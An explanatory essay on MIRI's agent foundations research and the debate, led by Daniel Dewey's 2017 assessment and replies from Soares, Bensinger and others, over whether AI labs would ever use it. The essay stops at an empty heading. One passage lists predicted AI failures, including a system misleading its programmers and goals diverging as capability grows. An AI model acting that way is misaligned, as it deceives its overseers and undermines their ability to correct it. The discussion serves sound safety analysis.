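# MIRI's replies to the worry that AI labs would not adopt its agent foundations work

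## Daniel Dewey's doubts about who would use the theory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. It was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for several years mainly wrote and spoke about those risks. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, most of it mathematical. Its agent foundations programme sought a basic theory of systems that reason, decide and pursue goals. It was unclear whether the people who build advanced AI would have any use for such a theory, and one of MIRI's funders set out this doubt in detail.

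That funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2016 it recommended a $500,000 grant, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest to that date. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that it had decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years because it had strong reservations about the research. Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, had spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. In July 2017 he published his own assessment, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He described it as a snapshot of his beliefs and thought parts of it would very likely turn out to be wrong.

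### What highly reliable agent design covers

Dewey assessed one part of agent foundations, highly reliable agent design (HRAD). The name comes from MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Dewey understood HRAD as the search for a "complete, principled, and theoretically satisfying" account of the basics of reasoning and choice, and he listed four topics.

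Epistemology here means a theory of learning for a machine that is part of the world it learns about. In the classic model, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, a learner receives one bit at a time from an environment and predicts the next ones, favouring simple explanations. The learner is not part of the environment. A real AI runs on hardware that its environment can overheat, copy or switch off, and Solomonoff's model does not account for that.

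Soares and Fallenstein's example for decision theory is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Under standard causal reasoning, it should treat the copy's move as fixed and defect. But two identical deterministic programs must make the same move, so they can only both cooperate or both defect, and this reasoning leads to the worse outcome.

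Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already believes but would take too much computation to work out. An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gave the example of whether the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7, which nobody knows. Traditional probability theory makes the probability either 0 or 1, since the answer is only a matter of computation, while a sensible person would say about 1/10.

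Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, concerns how a system can trust a successor smarter than itself. An AI that designs a better version of itself cannot check in advance everything the new version will do, because if it could, the new version would not be smarter. It has to reason about the successor in general terms instead. Formal proof is difficult to use for this because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on proof therefore cannot easily show that another agent that reasons the same way is trustworthy.

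Ideally, Dewey wrote, the pieces would combine into a full description, ignoring efficiency, of an AI pursuing a goal in the world. He thought the result might look like a modified version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's 2000 model of an ideal agent that acts as well as learns. At each turn, AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its history, weights each one by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its program in bits, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. It also keeps Solomonoff's separation of the agent from its environment.

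### The case for HRAD, and how much of it Dewey accepted

Dewey had often come away from conversations with MIRI without crisp reasons for its belief in HRAD. After he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments, he fell back on a simple one, in wording he shared with Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
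2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues something its makers did not intend.
4. Without such a description, then, designers are likely to make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe. The right path is to understand the system deeply, starting with that description.

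The argument rests on problems nobody has foreseen rather than on any particular failure that HRAD would prevent. Dewey compared it to the case for basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that no one could have predicted.

He accepted much of this. He agreed that AIXI, Solomonoff's model and causal decision theory are unsatisfying descriptions of good reasoning, mostly or entirely for MIRI's reasons. He agreed that for certain systems there will be a point after which people cannot intervene, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried if they have no description of an advanced AI that makes them confident in it. He disagreed with MIRI about whether HRAD would supply such a description.

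The worry that AI labs would not adopt the theory combines three of Dewey's doubts: the theory may not fit real systems, AI researchers show little interest in it, and other methods may make it unnecessary. Dewey never states non-adoption by labs as a separate objection, or argues that the theory would work and companies would ignore it anyway. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) later made an argument about companies' motives in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They judged that work of this kind was unlikely to make current or near-future systems more useful, which leaves a company with little commercial reason to pursue it.

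### Whether the theory would fit real systems

Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at about 25%, with a question mark after the figure. He expected HRAD to produce complete axiomatic descriptions, which are sets of axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning and are chosen because they or their consequences are desirable. He had found no case where such a description had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or design a system that avoided one. His strongest examples were AIXI and Solomonoff's model, since both are very similar to HRAD and neither seemed to have been used in real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought logical uncertainty might one day inspire researchers in the same way, but that is a much weaker claim than the one he understood MIRI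 to be making.

Efficiency was another problem. A description that ignores it needs approximating before anyone can run it, and the approximation may lose the properties that made the original attractive. Dewey said he had gathered no evidence on this point, but the 2016 reviews contain a good illustration. MIRI's paper "Inductive Coherence" gives an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical statements satisfy certain sanity conditions in the limit. One of Open Philanthropy's advisors noted that with limited computing, such a system could still declare itself certain of something it had not proved, so long as it would correct itself given more computing. An outside reviewer added that the algorithm's running time was doubly exponential.

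Dewey allowed that one could perhaps describe a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences step by step, as an approximation of Solomonoff's learner. But even if correct, that description would not necessarily help an engineer understand how the network works or how it might fail.

The lack of precedents is suggestive, but Dewey conceded that people might not have tried hard enough. Attempts to apply the theory were most likely to raise his estimate. In the comments under his post, he suggested trying it on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo has to estimate the results of game-tree calculations that would take too much computation to carry out, and he thought HRAD might help explain how such a system could fail. Much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like the machine learning of 2017. Seven years later, Delaney and colleagues wrote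 that developers generally train advanced systems by deep learning, the many-layered neural network method that was already dominant in 2017.

How damaging this doubt is depends on what HRAD is for. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) separate four arguments for the work. The most modest is that it has some incidental value for safety. Another, which MIRI later pressed in 2018, is that it would make researchers less confused. The other two are that it would produce a theory precise enough to build an agent from the ground up, or to predict the behaviour of any agent. Rice and Manheim read Dewey as replying mainly to the argument about building an agent, by saying that even a precise theory would not be enough to align real AI. His evidence about axioms and approximations is much weaker against the claim about confusion.

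### What the reviews say about researchers' interest

HRAD had won fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than Dewey would have expected of a very promising programme. He did not put a separate number on this doubt, which rests mainly on the review that Open Philanthropy organised before the 2016 grant. MIRI submitted five recent papers or results, four on logical uncertainty and one on systems that reason about themselves. The reviewers were seven computer science professors, one graduate student and four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The outside reviewers saw only four of the five because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the fifth, an unpublished result on logical induction, confidential. Dewey and Christiano reviewed that result from a presentation instead.

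Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The main exception was Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper, which gave a proof system a way to reason about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. By contrast, a reviewer of a paper on predicting slow computations thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

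These verdicts concern quality, and quality is a different matter from usefulness. Open Philanthropy commissioned the outside reviews to help it judge MIRI's progress, and relied on its advisors for the question of relevance to AI risk. The advisors did not think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Even the Fallenstein and Kumar paper left one of them cold as safety research, because he or she expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and not by proving theorems. (Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that building AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal".)

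So the judgement of relevance rests on four advisors, whose view Dewey called probably his biggest single piece of evidence on researchers' interest. A commenter under his post noted that all four either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Another replied that Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach. Christiano was also the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work, so simple prejudice is a poor explanation for the advisors' view, though four people is a very small sample.

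Dewey thought part of the silence came from researchers being put off by MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual way of writing. But the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and other MIRI topics had found a following. Stuart Russell, for instance, had made aligning AI with human values a central theme of his work.

Dewey gave a counterexample of his own from philosophy. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for that field, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He did not apply the same explanation to HRAD because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory thought well of it, whereas he knew of no comparable endorsement of HRAD from AI researchers.

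Within months, Open Philanthropy received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (Open Philanthropy, 2017), dated October 16, 2017, describes the review and announces MIRI's next grant, $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisors' opinions, but it now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's research might turn out to be extremely valuable. The review weakens the argument from silence but does little to weaken the argument about fit, because the praise was for a piece of theory that nobody had yet applied to a working system.

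### Whether other methods would make it unnecessary

Dewey was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising than HRAD. He mainly had in mind what he called learning to reason from humans, an idea he took largely from Christiano. Machine learning systems usually learn how to make decisions as a by-product of some other task, such as earning reward. Dewey suggested training the reasoning directly to match what people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorse. Designers could also train the system to notice unfamiliar situations and consult people before acting.

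Christiano had argued that the learning need not be perfect, because a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed, and a roughly right start would lead it to ask questions and improve. Dewey added that the approach suited existing AI research, and that if it did need HRAD's kind of understanding, failures in earlier systems would probably show this. He admitted that some failures might appear only in very powerful systems.

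Dewey stopped at 75% partly because aligning a system much more powerful than a person might be harder with learned rules than with formal ones, and partly because parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might prove necessary. A commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano granted the basic point but replied that his proposals were more concrete and so easier to criticise, and that many of their problems would also affect MIRI's programme.

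Later publications from the leading labs support Dewey on this point. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback and two fell under "safety by design", the category that includes agent foundations. The count doesn't show whether feedback will be enough. The central technique in the human feedback category rewards outputs that people judge helpful, whereas Dewey wanted people to approve of the reasoning. People also find it harder to judge outputs as AI grows more capable.

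### The overall estimates and the advice on funding

If HRAD reached a high level of maturity and relatively little other alignment research took place, Dewey gave it something like a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI around the time any advanced AI became possible. He lowered this to around 10% once he allowed for other research, and he thought the lower figure should guide decisions.

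Both figures are judgements, not products of his figures for the separate doubts. Multiplying the 25% chance that HRAD applies by the 25% chance that nothing else looks more promising would give about 6%. The 20% also reflects researchers' lack of interest, for which he gave no figure. MIRI's own optimism made Dewey less doubtful. He respected its staff's record of thinking about AI risk, and he thought it would be a mistake to give them only a 1% chance of being nearer the truth than he was.

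Dewey thought a 10% chance that HRAD would be very helpful was enough to justify some funding. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants to come from drawing new researchers into AI safety, and HRAD did little of that. But few other funders were likely to support it, and MIRI could use more money immediately. He wanted enough work to continue for other researchers to come across it, and for its importance to become clear if he had underrated it. MIRI's existing size seemed about right for that, and he was ambivalent about funding more.

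## Soares and Bensinger on how theory would help developers

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied in the comments on Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*. He kept his public reply short because MIRI and Open Philanthropy were still discussing many of Dewey's points in private. He thought Dewey's four-step argument was a decent summary of why MIRI prioritized HRAD, but he reworded the step about minor mistakes.

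### Which design mistakes matter

Dewey had written that even minor mistakes in an advanced AI were likely to cause catastrophic misalignment. Soares preferred to say that many mistakes that look small early in the design process make the finished system extremely difficult to align with its operators' intentions. His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to store text as a run of characters followed by a zero, without recording its length. A program that misses the zero, or copies the text into too small a space, can read or overwrite neighbouring memory. Such errors are still, decades later, a major source of security holes.

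The example supports the claim that an early choice can be hard to undo. It is weaker as an argument for theory, because programmers already knew they could store the length first, and a deeper account of computation would not necessarily have led C's designers to do so.

Soares also rejected a stricter reading of MIRI's position, that the code of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, had to be bug-free or proven safe before anyone ran it. He expected any large software product to have plenty of trivial flaws. He thought even a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that didn't work, though it might also produce one so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to deploy it. If a safety-conscious team's AGI project failed, he thought the team would most likely either be unable to reach AGI at all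 or see that its system was misaligned but be unable to find a fix in any reasonable time.

A team in that last position knows it has a problem and has a strong reason to use a theory that helps. But Soares was describing developers who care about safety and would hold back a system they knew to be misaligned. His scenario gives less reason to expect that a company willing to release the system anyway would use the theory.

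### Logical uncertainty and foreseeable failures

Dewey had presented the case for HRAD as resting on unforeseen problems. Soares put less emphasis on these, writing that MIRI often focused on kinds of failure it thought were easy to foresee, and chose basic research problems whose solutions should make many of those failures easier to deal with.

Soares used logical uncertainty as his example. MIRI studied it because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to handle two kinds of uncertainty, not because it had in mind a particular accident that would follow if developers neglected the subject. If an AI's plan relies on a complicated program, the AI may not know what data the program will receive, which is ordinary uncertainty about the world. It may also be unable to work out what the program will do with given data, even though the code already determines the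 answer, which is logical uncertainty. Developers who understand only the ordinary kind do not fully understand how their system forms beliefs. Soares thought they needed that understanding to make sure the processes searching for good plans inside the system serve the intended goals. He expected this to be particularly hard to improvise late in development, and thought that developers without the theory would have to make many key design decisions by guesswork and trial and error.

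Dewey found this confusing. He asked for an example of a foreseeable failure that HRAD would address, and pointed out that logical uncertainty looked like a case where MIRI was explicitly not using concrete failures to choose its research.

The answer, which Rice and Manheim attribute to Soares, listed several predictable failures. A system may favour extreme solutions at the edge of what is possible. It may pursue something that matches the intended goal while the system is weak but diverges from it as the system grows more capable. It may also have an incentive to mislead its programmers, if it expects their false beliefs to help it. MIRI expected HRAD to help with many such failures together, "in a gestalt way". A basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning, or reasoning about what would happen if one acted differently, would help people understand the first AGI systems in general,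 making them more likely to build systems that avoid deception and other known problems. Soares conceded that there was usually no simple link between one open problem and one failure, but MIRI would have had different priorities if it had expected a very different set of failures.

This removes the apparent contradiction, since known failures can guide the choice of a whole programme without determining each problem in it. It also makes the programme hard to test. One commenter complained that HRAD had no empirical feedback, and said they would pay more attention once a safety theory paper proposed an experiment that could disprove its theory. Dewey also wanted people to try HRAD on existing systems, but Soares did not propose a test.

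### Bayes and Pearl as models

Part of Dewey's evidence that the theory would not fit real systems was that nobody seemed to have used AIXI in one. Soares instead explained this by saying that AIXI combines ideas the field already had, such as complexity penalties and tree search, and that combining them adds little for someone who already knows them.

His own examples of useful theory were Claude Shannon's work on information, Alan Turing's on computation, Thomas Bayes's rule for revising probabilities and Judea Pearl's account of cause and effect. He referred Dewey to the essay *MIRI's approach*, which describes how MIRI looks for research problems. MIRI asks what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were simpler, and expects the solutions to help people design safer AI systems "regardless of their architecture".

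Soares expected a good formal model of reasoning under logical uncertainty to be useful in the way Bayesian justifications are in machine learning. An engineer can use Bayes's rule to judge whether a method makes sense without building the method from it. Soares was unsure whether he and Dewey disagreed about how much such justifications help in practice or had only misunderstood each other about what counts as a basic insight.

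This is the best answer in the thread to the doubt about fit, because the theory could be useful even if no lab built a modified AIXI. Still, Soares's list contains only successes, so it doesn't show how often theories of this kind turn out to be useful. The answer is also close to saying that HRAD could serve as a source of inspiration, which Dewey had already called a weaker case for it.

Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, compared HRAD to the use of temporal logic in software engineering. Programs in which several processes share the same data are notoriously hard to get right, and temporal logic lets engineers state exactly what they want from them, for instance that a process waiting for a resource will eventually get it. The logic doesn't cover the user interface or memory use, and engineers still have to write the program after stating its requirements. Sotala suggested that HRAD might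 similarly describe part of an AI without ever describing all of it. Dewey called the comparison interesting. It at least shows working engineers using a formal theory as a guide, though in a field where they can say fairly precisely what they want.

### Bensinger on formal verification

Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's research communications, returned to these questions on 9 April 2018 in a comment on a post on the forum LessWrong. The post's author thought agent foundations would supply formal specifications that people could check an AI's reasoning against. The post's example was logical induction, MIRI's 2016 theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The theory treats the probabilities as market prices, and a reasoner meets its standard if no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at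 those prices while risking only a limited amount. MIRI's algorithm for meeting the standard is far too slow to use. The post's author expected a real aligned AGI to meet the standard while looking very little like that algorithm.

Bensinger agreed that conceptual clarity was a key motivation for the work but said formal verification was not. He said logical induction was meant to improve understanding of good reasoning, so that developers "aren't flying blind" when they build systems that reason. He compared AI researchers to people trying to build a space rocket before anyone had developed calculus, an analogy that MIRI expanded later that year.

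Bensinger had made a related point under Dewey's post. A commenter had suggested that MIRI might prefer HRAD because it wanted to bring the risk of catastrophe close to zero, or to build an AI that could help create an ideal world. Bensinger replied that neither aim explained MIRI's choice of research. Dewey agreed, and added that every approach he knew of, including HRAD, would fall well short of the certainty of a proof, but he thought successful HRAD would make it easier to give formal arguments for some parts of a system's safety.

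Giving up verification makes adoption easier, because a lab would not have to redesign its systems around what it could prove. But someone still has to use the clearer concepts to make design decisions, and neither Soares nor Bensinger described a case where work on logical uncertainty had changed such a decision. The logical induction criterion also gives engineers little guidance, because it concerns long-run behavior. A system could meet it and still reason badly for as long as anyone used it.

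### How precise the theory would have to be

How much HRAD must achieve depends on which argument for it one accepts. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it still works two or more levels of abstraction away from its subject, and imprecise if it works at most one level away. Physics is their example of a precise theory, while an imprecise theory is more like a locally useful analogy. They sort the arguments as follows, using MIRI's word "deconfusion" for research that lets people think about a subject without talking nonsense.

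| Argument for HRAD | What the research must produce | Who has made it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental value | Some knowledge that is useful for safety | Wei Dai, about decision theory |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without a final theory | Soares, Bensinger and others at MIRI |
| Precise specification | A theory precise enough to build at least one aligned AGI | Abram Demski of MIRI, who argued that it is possible |
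| Prediction | A theory precise enough to predict how any AI will behave | John Wentworth, and apparently nobody at MIRI |

Soares's and Bensinger's comments fall under the deconfusion case for HRAD, so showing that HRAD will never yield a precise theory would not refute them. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that imprecise theories would not be enough. Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, explained Shah's reasoning: HRAD would have to influence machine learning, which would then have to influence AGI, and an imprecise theory cannot be relied on across that many steps. A commenter on Rice's post made an exception for ideas that concern AGI directly. The commenter thought that correcting the belief that people could always just unplug a dangerous AI was useful without a precise theory, but did not think HRAD was that direct.

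Another commenter there gave an example of theory guiding practice despite such a gap. Q-learning is a method of learning from reward that provably reaches the right answer under suitable conditions, but it is impractical for large problems. Researchers designed deep Q-learning by analogy with it, and the newer method works in practice but had no such known guarantee. This is a better precedent for MIRI than AIXI, since an idealised method clearly shaped a real one. It also supports Dewey's worry about approximation, because the proof for Q-learning did not extend to deep Q-learning.

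### Routes that do not depend on researchers' interest

Soares's and Bensinger's comments mainly address whether the theory would fit real systems. Neither responded to Dewey's evidence that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about HRAD. Another commenter, with four years in the field, thought the researchers' silence was weak evidence because most of them were not thinking about MIRI's problems. That may be true, but it makes adoption look less likely. Soares and Bensinger also offered little argument against Dewey's preferred alternative, learning to reason from humans, beyond Soares's warning about late improvisation.

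Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, gave a fuller account of the motivation in 2017, after a conversation with Soares. She distinguished reasoning that a system's designers understand from reasoning that arises inside its components without their understanding it. AlphaGo's designers, for example, understood its tree search and training method, but not how its neural network picked promising moves. In her account, MIRI's main concern rested on the premise that the first AI systems able to change the world's course would be good at planning from predicted consequences. If that planning arose inside a component, it would probably come with a more or less random goal. She described HRAD's main purpose as finding a simple core of good reasoning and making sure that people developed AI around it.

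This would require far more of the labs than clearer concepts would. Taylor also admitted that the choice of topics such as decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to defend explicitly. Soares replied that people who understood good reasoning would be better equipped to build systems where it happens "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes". But he expected that people could build highly capable AI without this understanding, which means a lab racing for capability could skip the theory. He expected such AI to be much harder to align, and said he would be less worried if the understanding were necessary.

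Wei Dai, who also commented under Dewey's post, understood MIRI's idea to be that it would either convert mainstream AI research to its own design or gain a decisive advantage by being better in a few especially important domains. Another commenter thought MIRI was hopeful that fundamental insights would produce AI that is "just plain better", and recalled Soares citing Pearl's causal models as an insight of that kind. Labs would then switch out of self-interest, whatever they thought of the safety case. The commenter considered this very unlikely and had seen no good argument for it from MIRI. Another drawback is that careless developers could use the better methods too. Rice and Manheim report that Dai gave up work on decision theory partly because it might speed up AI capabilities.

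If MIRI or an ally built AGI itself, no lab would need to adopt MIRI's research. MIRI once stated this aim openly. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, an online discussion from 2014 or earlier, a reply on MIRI's behalf defined success as "actually constructing an FAI" (a Friendly AI, one whose goals are good for people) and added that it would be very dangerous for MIRI not to be trying. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013, Holden Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own Friendly AI, perhaps with another organisation, instead of producing research for everyone.

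The researcher Carl Shulman argued that a small team could hold itself to very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai quoted this in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* and objected that philosophers had fully solved almost none of their significant problems, and such a team would need to solve several of them. A later post, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, attributes MIRI's change of plan mainly to new evidence that alignment was technically difficult. Its author thought the plan was bad even without that evidence, because a small team was unlikely to find every hidden safety problem in time.

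It is unclear how much of the plan remained when Soares wrote to Dewey. In 2026 Dai said he remembered no clear retraction until much later, and that Taylor had told him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He also said MIRI was moving by 2016 towards more limited systems built for particular tasks. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who asked Dai for his evidence, thought the plan would at least have failed gracefully, since its first step was to solve agent foundations. Under the plan, MIRI would no longer have needed to persuade the labs, but it would have had to keep up with them. Christiano pointed out in Dewey's thread that MIRI's design would not have to match every rival, but would have to come close enough to gain a decisive advantage. He preferred to look for aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, so that safety would not depend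 on one project getting far ahead.

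## The Rocket Alignment Problem and the idea of deconfusion

In October 2018 MIRI published *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a much longer version of Bensinger's comparison between AI researchers and rocket builders without calculus. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it as a dialogue and had a draft by 2015. Its characters live in a world with aircraft but no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Alfonso, a sceptic, asks how Beth's mathematics would help the engineers who hope to build spaceplanes. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares MIRI's initials. She worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not arrive there, and that nobody knows where to point it instead.

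Most of what they discuss has a counterpart in AI:

| In the dialogue | In AI |
|---|---|
| Spaceplanes, as Alfonso imagines them | Today's machine learning systems, made more powerful |
| Evil spirits that take over spaceplanes | News stories about AI turning evil |
| "Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel" by cannon | "Good old-fashioned AI", which ran on hand-written logical rules |
| The tiling positions problem | Tiling agents |
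| Logical undiscreteness | Logical uncertainty |
| Steering fins that stop working high up | Corrections that stop working on a very capable AI |

### The cannonball and tiling agents

The tiling positions problem is how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth over and over, passing through its starting point each time. Beth cannot solve it, but a reader who knows some physics can. Take a perfectly round Earth with no air, a radius R of 6,371 km and a surface gravity g of 9.81 m/s². A ball moving in a circle at speed v needs an acceleration of v²/R towards the centre, and gravity supplies g. Setting the two equal gives

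v = √(gR) ≈ 7.9 km/s

and one trip round takes 2π√(R/g), or about 84 minutes. In its first second the ball falls 4.9 m. It also travels 7.9 km, and over that distance the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 m, so the ball is no nearer the ground. At 5 km/s the surface would curve away by only about 2 m in that second, and the ball would soon land.

Nobody builds rockets this way, and Beth knows that no real cannon is powerful enough. She uses cannons because gunners have already worked out much of the mathematics. She wants to understand the idea of an orbit, which applies far beyond cannons. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, and gravity weakens with the square of distance, so the Earth's pull there is about g/3,600. The same reasoning correctly gives the Moon a speed of about 1 km/s and a period of about 27 days. Someone who can derive these figures understands orbits well enough to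 start planning a trip.

The calculation also depends on observation. People had to measure g, and Newton could check his law of gravity against the movements of the Moon and planets. One later defender of agent foundations thought the rocket comparison was misleading for this reason. Infinitely many laws of motion are mathematically possible, and people can only find the real ones by watching how matter behaves.

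MIRI's tiling agents problem is part of Vingean reflection. An agent "tiles" if it would approve of building a successor that decides by the same standard, so that the pattern can repeat. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor with the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs to prove in general that whatever T proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem rules this out. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T can prove S. An agent that could prove the general claim could therefore prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. The original agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation's axioms have to be weaker than the last.

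Alfonso objects that real spaceplanes will not be aimed at the ground, so their designers need not worry about a cannonball falling. Beth agrees. She works on the cannonball problem because anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find it easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it. The rocket and AI tiling problems are less alike than their names suggest. One reader concluded that the link was mostly a pun, since understanding any curved path would help a rocket scientist, whereas an AI that designs its successors needs the repetition itself.

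Logical undiscreteness is a closer match. Beth's institute can't get from a changing acceleration to a changing position, so it tries adding up many small movements. Suppose an object's speed grows by 10 m/s every second. Treating the speed as constant within each second, at its starting value, gives a distance of 450 m after ten seconds. Steps of a tenth of a second give 495 m, and steps of a hundredth give 499.5 m. The answers approach 500 m, and calculus explains why. Alfonso can't imagine a pilot running out of tiny movements to add up. Dewey similarly asked for a failure that logical uncertainty would cause. Beth replies, much as Soares did in 2017, that the gap blocks understanding in several places at once, so no single accident corresponds to it.

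### Beth's answer to the adoption worry

Beth repeatedly tells Alfonso that he assumes too direct a connection between her mathematics and future rocket designs. She doesn't think current designs are one or two fixes away from working. She also doesn't want engineers to build rockets the way her institute's papers describe, at least until researchers can answer basic questions such as why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun. If AI is in the same position, the fact that no lab was using HRAD in 2017 is only weak evidence against HRAD.

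Beth also says it doesn't matter who launches, because Google, the US government and North Korea all have the same chance of landing on the Moon if none of them can aim. This only postpones the adoption problem. Once somebody can aim, it matters a great deal whether the people launching have learned how, and she never explains how they would. The rocket setting also makes adoption look easy, because everyone in the dialogue wants to reach the Moon and a rocket that misses has plainly failed. An AI company can sell a capable system whose goals are slightly wrong and may not find out until much later, so it has less reason to look for the theory.

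Alfonso suspects that the mathematicians just want certainty. Beth replies that a theorem about a rocket in a vacuum guarantees nothing, but that a rocket which would reach the Moon in a vacuum might get there in practice with some steering jets. She thinks the present chance of success is roughly zero, and that even a design that seemed completely solid would have about an 85% chance in the best conditions. She values precision mainly because it lets people settle arguments. A colleague can show that a proposal fails if it is definite enough, while the supporter of a vague one can always answer that their rocket won't do that.

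### What MIRI means by deconfusion

The idea behind the dialogue is deconfusion, or learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. Nate Soares (2018) explained it with examples in MIRI's update on its new research directions, where he also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private.

Soares's first example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to show that 8 equals 0. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. In the late nineteenth century Georg Cantor compared infinite collections by pairing off their members. If eight new items are added to the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, one can pair the new items with 0 to 7 and each old number with the number eight higher. Nothing is left over, so the size has not changed. Subtraction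 fails because it has no single answer. Taking away every number from 8 upwards leaves eight numbers, while taking away the even numbers leaves infinitely many. By twenty Soares was no longer confused, though he lacked Cantor's talent, because he had learned the concepts from others.

In another example, from physics, Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects using an intuition he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and turned the intuition into a few equations that any physicist could learn. Soares compared MIRI's current research, at best, to Faraday's notes. He thought most scientists could reasonably ignore such notes and wait for the equations.

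In AI, Soares was confused about what it means for a system to reason about the real world. AlphaGo reasons only about a Go board, which is one reason nobody expects it to take over anything, however much computing power it has. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits does reason about the world despite knowing no physics. Soares could not say precisely how the two differ, so he could not say precisely when some alignment problems begin. He feared that developers could reach AGI without answering either question, since evolution produced human intelligence with no understanding involved.

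In the update, Soares also argued that clear ideas spread among scientists largely on their merits, while confused ones do not, because good scientists can tell that they are incoherent. He recalled that in 1998 even serious people objected that anyone could just unplug a dangerous AI. By 2018 a teenager could get past such objections by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and machine learning researchers had started to take the risk seriously. MIRI hoped to spread its understanding of alignment in the same way before anyone built AGI. But Soares's example was about spreading concern about a risk, and it is harder to persuade a company to change how it designs a product.

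Soares wrote in the update that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and that "they're not supposed to". He was excited by the theory because nobody could have written down anything of the kind a few years earlier. He saw the paper as evidence that its authors had become less confused, partly through writing it. He thought it also gave a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics at all. This largely concedes Dewey's point that HRAD had not helped anyone build or fix a system, but denies that this was a fair test of the work.

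Soares's historical examples are weaker support than they first appear, because in all of them useful results came before the clear theory, while MIRI was asking people to value the theory first. Faraday had built a simple electric motor and a generator long before Maxwell's equations, so other people could see that his intuitions were good. Soares also cites Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus thousands of years before it became a formal subject, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who put calculus on a firmer footing in the 1820s. By then, astronomers had been using calculus successfully for over a century.

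### Objections to the rocket analogy

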